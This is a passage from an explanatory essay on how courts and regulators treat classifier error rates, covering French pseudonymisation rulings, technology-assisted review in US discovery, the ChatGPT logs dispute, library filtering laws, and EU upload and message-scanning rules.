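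The CNIL also distinguished Cegedim Santé's data from a public database of health insurance payments that the company had cited in its defence. Each row in the public database described a payment, and nobody could follow one patient from month to month. Cegedim Santé's codes made it possible to follow a patient this way, and more data accumulated under each code over time.

The regulator fined three related companies: Cegedim Santé (€800,000), GERS (€800,000) and Santestat (€200,000). On 13 February 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld all three fines, according to HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation*. By March 2021, one of the group's two databases covered 13.4 million consultations and the other about 78 million client identifiers (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *France's High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization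 and Anonymization*).

The Conseil d'État (2026) states in its own summary that pseudonymised data are anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant. Inside Privacy's *France's Highest Administrative Court Upholds CNIL's Standard on Anonymization* adds that the judges considered it irrelevant whether the companies had tried to identify anyone, and that they saw particular risk where a patient's treatment was rare. They found no need to refer the case to the Court of Justice.

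IQVIA, a health data company, ran two French databases, one with data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other from several thousand doctors. It relied on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that the data were anonymous and the CNIL's rules did not apply. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) gives three reasons for rejecting this: each patient had a unique identifier, the data were very detailed, and someone could combine them with public information. IQVIA had also applied for authorisations to process personal data and had never before disputed that it was doing so. The CNIL fined it €5 million in May 2026 for failures including those of security and transparency.

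Regulators may also have to support their position. Italy's data protection authority penalised Cegedim's Italian subsidiary over similar data, and in December 2023 a judge in Milan wanted an independent expert to determine whether the data were anonymous. According to the CNIL, however, the judge left the fine in place and suspended only secondary penalties, such as publication of the decision.

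In the French cases, the patients' codes and histories identified them, so even software that found every name would not have helped the companies.

### Imperfect removal in Paris hospitals and French courts

An organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by accepting that its data are personal and using a classifier to reduce the risk. The public hospitals of Paris do this with the clinical notes in their research database. *EDS-PSEUDO* (Wajsbürt, 2024) describes their software, which combines a neural network with two kinds of rules. Some rules look for fixed patterns such as phone numbers. Others search each note for details already recorded in the patient's structured file, which is sensible because the hospital already knows the patient's name.

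The CNIL asks those who run such databases to follow the state of the art and remove as much identifying information as they can. This is a duty of care, and Wajsbürt cites transparency about the residual risk as a reason to validate the results. A missed name is an error to investigate and correct, but it doesn't invalidate the legal basis for the whole database, because that basis didn't depend on anonymity.

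The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, faces a stricter rule. It is responsible for publishing the judgments of the country's ordinary courts online for free, and it must pseudonymise them first (Cour de cassation's *CGU open data*). In 2019, it developed AI-based software to pseudonymise them.

AHJUCAF's *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), a presentation from an association of French-speaking supreme courts, explains that courts must always remove the names of parties and third parties from judgments. The judge who gives the decision can order the removal of anything else that threatens someone's privacy or safety. In practice, courts usually also remove addresses and identification numbers. The judge's order matters because software can learn to recognise addresses but cannot easily tell that one unusual fact would identify a witness to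 the neighbours.

Software of this type labels the words in a text by category, as OpenAI's Privacy Filter does. Etalab's French government guide, *Pseudonymiser des documents grâce à l'IA* (2023), grew out of a similar tool for the Conseil d'État. At the Cour de cassation, human annotators check the software's suggestions in a program called Label.

The error rate after this check is what matters for the court's duty. Suppose, for illustration, that each judgment mentions names ten times, the software finds 99% of those mentions, and annotators catch 90% of the ones it misses. About 1% of judgments, or 1,000 in every 100,000, would still contain a name. Measuring the real rate would require new readers to check a random sample of published judgments without seeing the software's suggestions.

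French law also lets anyone concerned ask the Cour de cassation at any time to hide further identifying details in a published judgment, or to restore details it has hidden. A designated member of the court decides. This procedure limits how long a missed name stays on the court's website, but not on the sites of companies that have already downloaded the judgment. Missing the name still breaks the rule on names, which has no exception for software errors.

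The court does not claim that the published judgments are anonymous. The AHJUCAF presentation calls the process partial anonymisation, or pseudonymisation, and gives readability as one of its aims. A reader who knows the parties will often recognise them from the facts, but a judgment without its facts would be of little use to lawyers. A report on Vie publique, a government information site, proposed letting professional users get judgments with fewer or no redactions if they sign an agreement with the court on how they will protect and reuse them.

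## Classifiers in court: document review and the ChatGPT logs

American courts deal with classifiers most often when lawyers use them to find evidence. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, a company may have to search millions of emails. Reading them all can cost more than the dispute is worth, so lawyers have a classifier pick out the ones to read, a method called technology-assisted review or predictive coding. Judges accept this method even though it routinely misses thousands of relevant documents.

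A lawyer who knows the case first labels a sample of the documents as relevant or irrelevant. The classifier learns from those labels and ranks the whole collection. Reviewers then read the documents in that order, starting with those ranked most relevant, and in many newer systems the classifier keeps learning from their decisions. They stop when few of the documents they reach are relevant. Finally, they read a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

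Suppose a company collects a million documents. Its reviewers read the top 150,000 and mark 60,000 as relevant. They then read a random 2,000 of the remaining 850,000 and find that 40 of them, or 2%, are relevant. That suggests about 17,000 relevant documents in the discarded pile, so

recall = 60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 17,000) = 78%.

Allowing for sampling error in the 2% figure, recall is probably between 72% and 83%.

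Lawyers call the 2% the elusion rate, and a low one can make a poor search look good. If the reviewers had found only 6,000 relevant documents and the elusion rate were still 2%, recall would be 26%. The company could truthfully tell its opponent that 98% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, although it had missed about three-quarters of the relevant ones.

### From *Da Silva Moore* to *Hyles*

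The leading early decision is *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case against an advertising group and its public relations firm, MSL. The case involved about three million emails. Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge (one who handles pretrial matters for a district judge) in the federal court in Manhattan, approved a plan under which MSL would label a random sample of 2,399 documents, train the classifier over several rounds and then check another 2,399 documents from those it had discarded. MSL also wanted to review only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an expected cost of $200,000. Peck refused to fix that number in advance because nobody yet knew what the lower-ranked documents contained.

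The plaintiffs objected that no lawyer could certify the results as complete. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to certify, after a "reasonable inquiry", that certain disclosures are "complete and correct". Peck held that this wording covers the basic information each side provides without being asked at the start of a case. A lawyer who answers a request for documents instead certifies that the answer follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. Peck added that with three million emails, no lawyer could honestly promise completeness, whatever the search method.

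The duty to search is therefore a duty of care. Rule 26(b)(1) limits it further by requiring discovery to be proportional. Courts weigh the burden and expense of discovery against its likely benefit, and also consider the amount in dispute and several other factors. This resembles Learned Hand's formula, with the value of the missing evidence in place of the harm avoided. A company with $50,000 at stake can stop searching much earlier than one with $500 million.

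Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, a dispute between two mining companies, Peck wrote that it was now "black letter law" that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review if it wants to. He also warned against holding the method to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. Good evidence supports that warning. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers search about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%.

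Manual review does better than that, but not as well as many lawyers assume. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack analysed results from a search contest run by a United States government institute. On average, technology-assisted reviews had 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for manual reviews. These results show what the method can do, but they may not be typical of law firms because the comparison covered only five topics and two of the most successful teams.

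Pauline Hyles, who was suing New York City for discrimination, asked Peck in 2016 to make the city use technology-assisted review instead of keywords. He agreed that this was usually the better tool but declined to order it, because the party that holds the documents is normally best placed to choose how to search them. He wrote that a time might come when it would be unreasonable not to use technology-assisted review, but "we are not there yet". So a party can comply with an inferior method if that method is still reasonable. The standard of reasonableness may rise as tools improve, but *Hyles* shows that it can lag behind the technology.

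A keyword search may have to pass the same kind of test as a classifier. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), an opioid case in Illinois, Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered the parties to sample the documents their keywords had not matched.

### Who decides how much recall is enough

No federal rule sets a minimum recall. Recall targets come from the parties, their experts and, occasionally, a court-appointed specialist. In *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a 2012 Virginia state court case about collapsed aircraft hangars, the defendants proposed 75% as an acceptable target, and the judge let them use predictive coding over the plaintiffs' objections.

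The most detailed standard comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in which buyers accused chicken producers of fixing prices. The federal court in Chicago appointed Grossman as special master, an expert who helps the judge manage part of a case. Her 2018 protocol also tests the human reviewers, whose mistakes the calculation above leaves out. An expert on the case reads 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the classifier excluded, without knowing which group each came from.

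The table applies the protocol to the same million documents, with invented results for the two new samples.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant, according to the expert | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 60,000 | 500 | 450 | 54,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 90,000 | 500 | 25 | 4,500 |
| Nobody reviewed | 850,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 17,000 |

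Recall is now 54,000 ÷ 75,500, or 72%. The reviewers' errors have cost six percentage points.

According to the protocol, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review can be adequate below that range or inadequate within it, depending on how many documents the search missed and what they contain. This is sensible because recall counts every relevant document equally, whether it is a lunch invitation or an email proposing to fix prices. The company can reasonably stop if the 40 missed documents in the sample repeat what the other side already has, but it should keep searching, even at 85% recall, if one of them reveals a meeting that nobody knew about.

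Parties sometimes aim for higher recall. In the tax case *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner*, they used a model set for 95% recall, with a precision of only about 3%. The tax authorities still complained that it had missed documents. Judge Ronald Buch of the United States Tax Court rejected the complaint in 2016 because the court's rules require a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect response.

Courts can accept 75% here, even though Judge Patel rejected 99.4% from Napster, partly because a missed document is easier to make up for than a missed song. A litigant who doesn't receive a relevant email may find the same facts in another email, question a witness about them or ask the judge to order a further search. A copyright owner has no comparable remedy once a song has spread. The cost of a document search must also be proportionate to the dispute, whereas Napster was under an order to stop an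 activity that was probably unlawful. Anyone who cites discovery cases to defend a 75% safeguard elsewhere would have to show that its misses are as easy to repair.

Lawyers can now have a language model check every document against a written description of what is relevant. Rule 26(g) is not specific to any technology, so the standard is still a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers can test the discarded documents in the same way as before. But if the model answers only yes or no, lawyers who find that recall is too low can't move further down a ranking, and must rewrite the instructions and run the model again. People also need to judge the test sample, because a second language model may miss the same documents as the first.

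### Privileged documents

A company does not have to hand over privileged documents, such as confidential emails asking its lawyers for legal advice. Suppose 1,000 of the 60,000 documents in the example are privileged and a filter catches 99% of them. The other ten go to the opponent. One of them might contain the lawyers' frank view of the weakest part of the case, and the opponent's lawyers can't forget what they have read. The company may also waive privilege, which means losing the right to keep the document out of the trial.

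*Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008) shows how relying on an untested filter can waive privilege. The defendants had screened their files with about 70 keywords and then handed over 165 documents they later claimed were privileged. Earlier, they had sought an agreement that would have let them take such documents back, but they dropped the request when they got more time for review. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm, of the federal court in Maryland, held that they had waived any privilege. They had not explained how they chose the keywords or what qualified them to design the search, and they had not sampled the files the search cleared to check for privileged ones.

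Grimm did not name an acceptable miss rate. The defendants lost because they had the burden of proving that their precautions were reasonable and had no evidence. A simple random sample would have cost little and would have either exposed the problem or given them evidence to show the judge.

Four months later, Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502. Under Rule 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive privilege if the holder "took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure" and promptly took reasonable steps to correct the error. According to the official note to the rule, a party that screens documents with advanced analytical software may, depending on the circumstances, have taken reasonable steps. So the law imposes only a duty of care even for privileged documents, where a miss does the most harm. But using such software might not be enough to meet that duty,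 and a party that never tested its software would be in much the same position as the *Victor Stanley* defendants.

Rule 502(d) offers better protection. It lets a federal court order that disclosure in the case does not waive privilege, regardless of how carefully the party screened its documents. A party that relies on a classifier to find privileged documents should ask for such an order before it hands anything over. Even with the order, the opponent may learn something from a document before returning it.

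### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the court had to consider people outside the case whose private information a classifier might miss. A judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases in Manhattan in April 2025, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. News publishers and authors accuse OpenAI of copying their work to train its models. They wanted users' ChatGPT conversations to see how often the chatbot reproduced that work.

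OpenAI stores tens of billions of these conversations. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, from which its own software would remove personal details. The publishers accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to seek more, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about whether the publishers would get the whole sample or only the relevant part.

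OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself. In a brief of 10 December, OpenAI (2025) proposed finding relevant conversations with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a conversation shares with an article. For everything else, it would use classifiers to report what people were using ChatGPT for, and the publishers would not read the conversations. The publishers' expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained the kind of output they were looking for, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million.

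The publishers denied that the rest were irrelevant. In a letter of 12 November, News Plaintiffs (2025) pointed to OpenAI's research suggesting that 14% to 24% of users look for the kinds of information publishers offer. OpenAI replied that a question about how to poach an egg has nothing to do with the publishers' claims.

If the low estimate is right, the usual test, sampling the discarded pile, would also be a poor check on OpenAI's plan. Suppose OpenAI's search found 600 relevant conversations and missed another 600. A random sample of 2,000 discarded conversations would most likely contain none of the missed ones, and the publishers would have to read about 100,000 to expect to find three. N-gram matching should catch long verbatim copies reliably, but it would miss close paraphrases, and the publishers would have had no practical way to find out how many.

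Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. In her *Order* of 7 November 2025, she wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why two safeguards did not adequately protect its users: the protective order, which restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it, and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification". On 3 December she refused to reconsider. She found that even conversations unrelated to the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, and she counted the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million as a third safeguard. Wang did not oppose classifiers in general. In May she had told the parties to avoid privacy problems by using classifiers to study a different set of OpenAI's logs.

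### What OpenAI said about its own redactions

OpenAI argued that its own software did not protect people well enough. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) called it "false" to describe the process as anonymisation or to suggest that it removed all privacy concerns. The process was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as medical details, trading strategies or confidential source code. In its formal objection of 24 November to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the litigation, OpenAI (2025) also pointed out that after AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, two *New York Times* reporters worked out who one of them was.

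The first problem would remain even if the software had perfect recall. With every name removed, the publishers' lawyers could still read about an illness someone had described. A miss rate matters only for the second problem, and neither Wang's November order nor OpenAI's three filings against her rulings give one. The order supports the word "exhaustive" only with a footnote saying that OpenAI had spent two and a half months on the work.

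The software's miss rate would have helped the court judge the risk. Suppose one conversation in ten contains a single identifying detail and the software misses 1% of those details. About 20,000 of the 20 million conversations would still contain one. At a miss rate of 5%, about 100,000 would. Wang could have asked OpenAI to have people check a random sample, as lawyers do with discarded documents.

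Judge Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, given the three safeguards. OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*. In that 2010 decision, the federal appeals court for New York blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped calls until a judge had limited it to relevant ones. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) quotes Stein as distinguishing those secretly recorded calls from conversations that users "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI". He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

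The smaller sample exposes fewer people, but it doesn't protect anyone whose conversation is in it. De-identification makes those people harder to identify. The protective order limits the damage when the software misses a name, and it is probably the most important of the three safeguards. Ryan Kriger, a former Federal Trade Commission privacy attorney, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone.

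Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) is less confident, because at least 100 lawyers appear on the docket and any of them could accidentally leak something. Both points have some force, but an accidental leak is a much smaller risk than publication. If OpenAI posted the same files online, they would have the same redactions but no protective order, and Stein's ruling would be little help to OpenAI. Stein was also reviewing Wang's orders only for clear error or a mistake of law, so he did not have to decide whether the software worked well.

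### Redacting too much

Techdirt also argued that OpenAI could not both hand over the conversations "in whole" and fully de-identify them, because the content itself can identify people. OpenAI had said in its November letter that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to produce the whole sample. On 15 January 2026, Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly and redact less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*.

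False positives were also a legal problem. News articles are full of names, places and dates, so software that removes too many of them could hide evidence that ChatGPT had copied an article. A party in OpenAI's position needs to measure both how much harmless text its software removes and how many identifiers it misses, and to agree on both figures with the other side before processing 20 million conversations.

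In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). She left the parties to discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

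The publishers asked for sanctions in July. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI redacted the 20 million conversations so heavily that they became "unusable", deleted or compressed billions of others, and skewed the sample by replacing millions of the conversations the publishers had chosen. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose. If the sample is skewed as they allege, no rate calculated from it can be trusted as an estimate for ChatGPT as a whole, however accurate the software that searched it.

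## Duties to filter online content and limits on blocking too much

The news publishers could complain about OpenAI's excessive redactions because they were parties to the case. When a filter wrongly blocks a web page or a post, the people affected are usually not involved in the operator's dealings with its regulator, and many never find out. Constitutional and human rights law protects them through the rights to speak, to read and to communicate in private. An operator that tries harder to catch unlawful content may infringe these rights, as with the website blocking in *UPC Telekabel*.

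### Library filters

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of 2000 requires American schools and libraries that accept federal discounts on internet access to certify that they use a filter. The filter must be one that "protects against" access to images that are obscene or child pornography and, when minors use the computers, images "harmful to minors". The words "protects against" make no allowance for images the filter misses. Most of those who responded to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the discounts, worried that no product on sale could block everything the Act covered. Some wanted those who signed the certificate to be protected from charges of making a false statement.

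In *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2001), the FCC presumed that Congress did not want to penalise schools and libraries that "act in good faith and in a reasonable manner". It refused to make them certify that their filters were effective, or record how often the filters failed or blocked harmless material. It expected that it would "rarely, if ever" investigate whether a certification was true. A library that knowingly violated its certification would have to repay its discounts for the period of the violation.

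The FCC thus read an unqualified phrase as a light duty of care, since a library could comply without knowing its filter's recall. That reading was reasonable for a small library with no means of testing software, especially as Congress had told another federal agency to evaluate the filters. A company that builds its own classifier and can easily test it has a much weaker claim to the same leniency.

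### What the filters wrongly blocked

Libraries and library users challenged CIPA, arguing that the filters blocked too much. In 2002, three judges of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that each of the four leading programs wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of web pages, even by the filtering companies' own definitions of categories such as "sex".

One expert for the challengers, Benjamin Edelman, ran 500,000 web addresses through the four programs and compiled a list of almost 6,800 that at least one program blocked. A team recruited by Joseph Janes, a professor of library science, then reviewed a random sample of 699 and decided that 474 of them (68%) would be useful to library patrons. The judges accepted some of the government's criticisms of this method but concluded that the list contained at least a few thousand errors. They also noted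 that Edelman had tested only a tiny part of the web.

The programs blocked the sites of an orphanage in Honduras, a Buddhist nun and a candidate for the California State Assembly. All four blocked a page about bad breath. Some errors came from shortcuts the companies took to reduce misses, such as blocking all of Salon magazine because it had a sex column, or blocking an IP address that many unrelated sites shared. Others arose because the companies seldom rechecked sites whose contents or owners had changed.

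The judges also found that "no presently conceivable technology" could determine whether an image met the legal definitions. Obscenity, for example, depends partly on community standards and on whether a work has serious artistic or scientific value, so a filter that recognises nudity very accurately can still misjudge whether an image is legally obscene.

Both sides could find a favourable error rate in the same evidence. The challengers' lawyer told the Supreme Court that there were about 11 million websites, of which 100,000 were sexually explicit, and that the filters wrongly blocked roughly another 100,000, according to Slashdot's *The DOJ's New Spin on Blocking Software*. The wrongly blocked sites were about 0.9% of all sites, which is close to the false positive rate, but half of the sites blocked, which is one minus precision. The Slashdot post gives the first figure as a hundredth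 of one percent, which looks like a slip.

The government's expert found that between 6% and 15% of the blocked sites he examined in public libraries did not fit the filters' definitions. This is far lower than the challengers' 50%, which is also a share of blocked sites. The gap probably arose because he looked at sites that library patrons had tried to visit. Patrons presumably sought out pornography more often than it would appear in a random sample of websites, and a higher base rate raises precision.

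The district court struck down CIPA's library provisions. The school provisions remained in force because nobody had challenged them (LLRX, *The Children's Internet Protection Act*, 2002).

### Unblocking as the remedy

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a plurality of four, reasoned that libraries have always chosen what to stock, and that an adult who reaches a blocked page can ask a librarian to unblock it or turn the filter off. The reversal did not require finding that the filters were more accurate than the trial court had thought.

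Justice Anthony Kennedy cast one of the other two votes, and his was conditional. Adults could bring a new challenge based on what happened to them if a library could not promptly unblock a site or disable the filter, or if its procedures seriously burdened them in some other way. Under his approach, the relevant measures are therefore the share of wrongly blocked pages that stay blocked after someone asks for access and how long the request takes.

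Someone looking for information about a sexual disease may be too embarrassed to ask a librarian to unblock a site. The trial judges took this embarrassment seriously, but Rehnquist thought the Constitution did not guarantee that people could use a library without it. When an operator relies on appeals, the number of complaints will understate its false positives, particularly on sensitive subjects.

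The case gives less support to filtering requirements in other settings. CIPA made filtering a condition of federal funding, which libraries could refuse. Patrons who disliked the filter might have had internet access at home. A law requiring every internet provider to install the same filters would leave adults with no such alternatives, and courts would probably scrutinise it much more strictly.

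### Filters as the better alternative

Within a few years, the government and civil liberties groups had exchanged positions on filters. The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to give minors access to material that was harmful to them. Websites had a defence if they restricted access through reasonable and feasible measures, such as requiring a credit card. The law's challengers argued that filters used by parents could protect children without the threat of prison for publishers, so the government now had reason to show how badly filters worked.

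In 2004 the Supreme Court kept COPA on hold and asked the trial court in Philadelphia to consider how the technology had changed, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Judge Lowell Reed held a trial and in 2007 barred the government from enforcing the law. He found that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material.

The government's experts had tested several filters on three collections of web pages. AOL's filter blocked the most explicit material in each.

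| Pages tested | Explicit pages AOL blocked | Explicit pages other filters blocked | Other pages AOL blocked | Other pages other filters blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the most popular searches | 98.7% | 87.4% to 98.6% | 19.6% | 2.9% to 32.8% |
| Results of randomly chosen searches | 93.8% | 56.6% to 90% | 12.5% | 0% to 20.7% |
| Random pages from search indexes | about 91% | 39.8% to 87.6% | about 23% | 0.4% to 21.9% |

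Filters did best on popular pages because filtering companies check those first. Reed gave weight to this result because children are also most likely to find those pages. He rejected the figures in the two right-hand columns as unreliable because the testers had sometimes counted a filter as wrong when it correctly blocked violence or another category its settings covered.

Even a filter with a false positive rate at the low end of those ranges would wrongly block many sites. The Sun Journal reported that the same government study estimated that 1.1% of catalogued websites were sexually explicit. At that base rate, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would block nearly as many sites that are not sexually explicit as sites that are.

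Reed considered failing to block harmful content the more important error here. A parent who finds that a filter has blocked a harmless site can add it to a list of permitted sites, and adults elsewhere lose no access. In the library case, a public institution had imposed the filter on adults, so the blocking of harmless sites was the main constitutional problem. The same software with the same error rates can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who controls it.

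The challengers also did not need nearly perfect filters, only filters that worked at least as well as the criminal law that would have replaced them. COPA could do little about foreign sites, and Reed found that "all but the worst performing filters" were far more effective than the law. He also found that no age check then on the market reliably established who was at the keyboard. Many minors had access to payment cards, and a child could type in a parent's name and address.

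That comparison now carries less legal weight. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring many pornographic sites to verify users' ages. The majority applied a test that is less demanding than the one in the COPA litigation and does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method that works. Challengers may no longer be able to defeat this type of age-check law by showing that filters would work just as well.

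### Removal within 48 hours

Congress designed the Take It Down Act of 2025 around individual complaints. It covers intimate images published without the consent of the person they show, including realistic AI-generated fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify and remove known identical copies.

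The first of these duties is close to a duty of result. The platform knows which image to remove, so it can't defend a failure to remove it by saying that its classifier gave the image a low score. The second is a duty of care, and its wording suits hash matching and creates no obvious need for a learned classifier. The platform does not have to search for intimate images that nobody has reported.

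The word "identical" is ambiguous. A cropped or lower-resolution copy of the image is not strictly identical to the original, but it leaves the victim no better off. Perceptual hashing can catch many such copies at little extra cost. A platform that already uses it against child abuse material would find it awkward to explain why it searched only for exact copies here, although it could argue that the Act requires no more.

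The Act does much less about false positives. A platform that removes an image in good faith, based on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act does not require the platform to offer the person who posted it an appeal. The Federal Trade Commission can, however, act against a platform that leaves up an image it should have removed. With two days to decide and liability only for leaving images up, a cautious platform will remove most of what people report, including some news photographs and lawful adult material. The First Amendment binds the government and not the platform, so a person whose lawful picture is removed would have to challenge the Act itself for encouraging the removal.

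### Upload filters and *Poland v Parliament*

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms such as YouTube liable when users upload protected works without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it shows, among other things, that it made "best efforts" to keep out specific works for which the copyright owners had supplied the necessary information. But under the same article, these efforts must not prevent users from uploading lawful content, such as a review that quotes a film or a parody of a song.

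Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the parts of Article 17 that led to filtering. It argued that platforms could comply only by screening every upload with software, and that this threatened freedom of expression.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court agreed that platforms receiving very large numbers of uploads would need automatic filters and that screening before publication restricts expression. But it upheld Article 17 because of the accompanying limits. A filter that might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also cannot be required to block uploads if they would have to make their own legal assessment to know whether the content infringes. Users must have a fast complaints procedure that includes human review.

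Article 17 therefore imposes a duty of care for misses and something close to a duty of result for false positives. Many operators assume the reverse, and the difference affects where they should set their thresholds. If a platform is unsure whether a clip is a parody, the safer choice under the judgment is generally to leave it up until the copyright owner makes a case against it.

Better recognition software would not prevent platforms from blocking lawful uploads, because an upload can contain a copyrighted song without infringing copyright. Suppose a fingerprinting tool finds 10,000 uploads containing a certain song, and every match is correct. If 300 of those uploads are lawful reviews or parodies and the platform blocks all 10,000, 3% of its blocks are wrong. The tool's developer could still truthfully report no errors, because the tool identified the song correctly each time.

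The Court gave no figure for "adequately". The rule can plausibly be read to mean that a platform must not use a filter that it knows will routinely block lawful uploads, leaving users to complain afterwards. A stricter reading, under which a single blocked parody would break the rule, is less plausible because the Court would hardly have relied on a complaints procedure if it had expected no mistakes.

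Germany turned the principle into limits that software can measure. German law presumes that certain uploads are lawful, and platforms must normally keep them online while a dispute is pending. An upload qualifies if it uses less than half of a work, combines it with other content, and takes no more than 15 seconds of film or audio. Users can also mark longer extracts as permitted. Some infringing clips will stay up for a while under this rule, and it doesn't cover a parody that needs the whole song. But a platform can test whether its filter follows the 15-second limit, which is hardly possible with a standard as vague as "adequately".

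### Scanning private messages

Private messages have stronger legal protection than public posts. The EU's ePrivacy Directive makes them confidential, and since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. Regulation 2021/1232 created a temporary exception that let providers keep scanning for child sexual abuse material and grooming. Scanning was voluntary, so a provider did not break the regulation by missing an illegal image. Its accuracy conditions mainly protect people whose innocent messages the software might flag.

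Both that regulation and its 2026 replacement require scanning technology to be "sufficiently reliable", in that it limits the rate of errors "to the maximum extent possible". Providers must also correct the consequences of errors without delay. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) contains the text of the replacement, including an introductory paragraph explaining that "errors" here means false positives.

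"The maximum extent possible" is more sensibly read alongside the same paragraph's reference to the state of the art in the industry. Read literally, it would require a threshold so high that the software flagged nothing, since no other setting eliminates false positives. Under the more sensible reading, a provider should be able to show that no available tool finds a similar amount of abuse with fewer false positives. To show this, the provider has to know its recall, even though the regulation does not require that figure.

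A person must confirm any flag for grooming or for material not already identified as abuse before the provider reports it to the police or a child protection organisation. This should keep many false positives from reaching the police, but moderators will still have read innocent private conversations. Software that scans text may detect patterns suggesting abuse but must not be able to "deduce the substance" of messages. A tool that looks for a few warning signs, such as a large age gap, fits this rule better than a language model that works out what a conversation is about, so the language model might be unlawful even though it is more accurate.

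Providers had to publish their error figures, but these were of limited use. The 2024 figures described earlier were 0.54% for Google's hash matching and 13% for Yubo's detection of new material and grooming. Breyer, a campaigner against message scanning, reports in the critique *Chat control evaluation report* that Yubo's figure had been 20% the year before. Microsoft told the Commission it had too little data to calculate an error rate. Providers also did not use the standard reporting form.

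The European Commission had to assess whether the scanning was proportionate. Breyer quotes its conclusion that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", followed by its statement that nothing indicated the exception was disproportionate. He calls this an argument from ignorance, and he is right that missing data cannot justify an intrusion into private messages. But missing data also don't show that the scanning fails, since investigators may be identifying children from these reports even if nobody has linked the reports to convictions.

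Breyer also cites an error rate of 50% to 75%, which he attributes to German police and a former EU commissioner. This rate may well measure something different, such as the share of reports that do not describe a crime under national law. For example, the police can correctly decide that a picture is a family's beach photograph after a moderator has correctly confirmed that it shows a naked child.

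The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that Parliament voted by 311 to 228 in March 2026 against the Commission's proposal to extend the exception, which expired after 3 April. For almost four months, providers had no specific EU rule allowing them to scan private messages. Classifier quality was irrelevant during that time, since even a tool with no false positives would have interfered with confidential communications without this legal basis.

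*Amendment 30* (Sippel and Joveva, 2026) would have limited the exception to known material, which providers can find by hash matching. This would have excluded the classifiers with the highest error rates, but it would also have prevented providers from looking for newly made images. The Commission says reports of such images have risen more than 200-fold in three years (CADE, *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, 2026).

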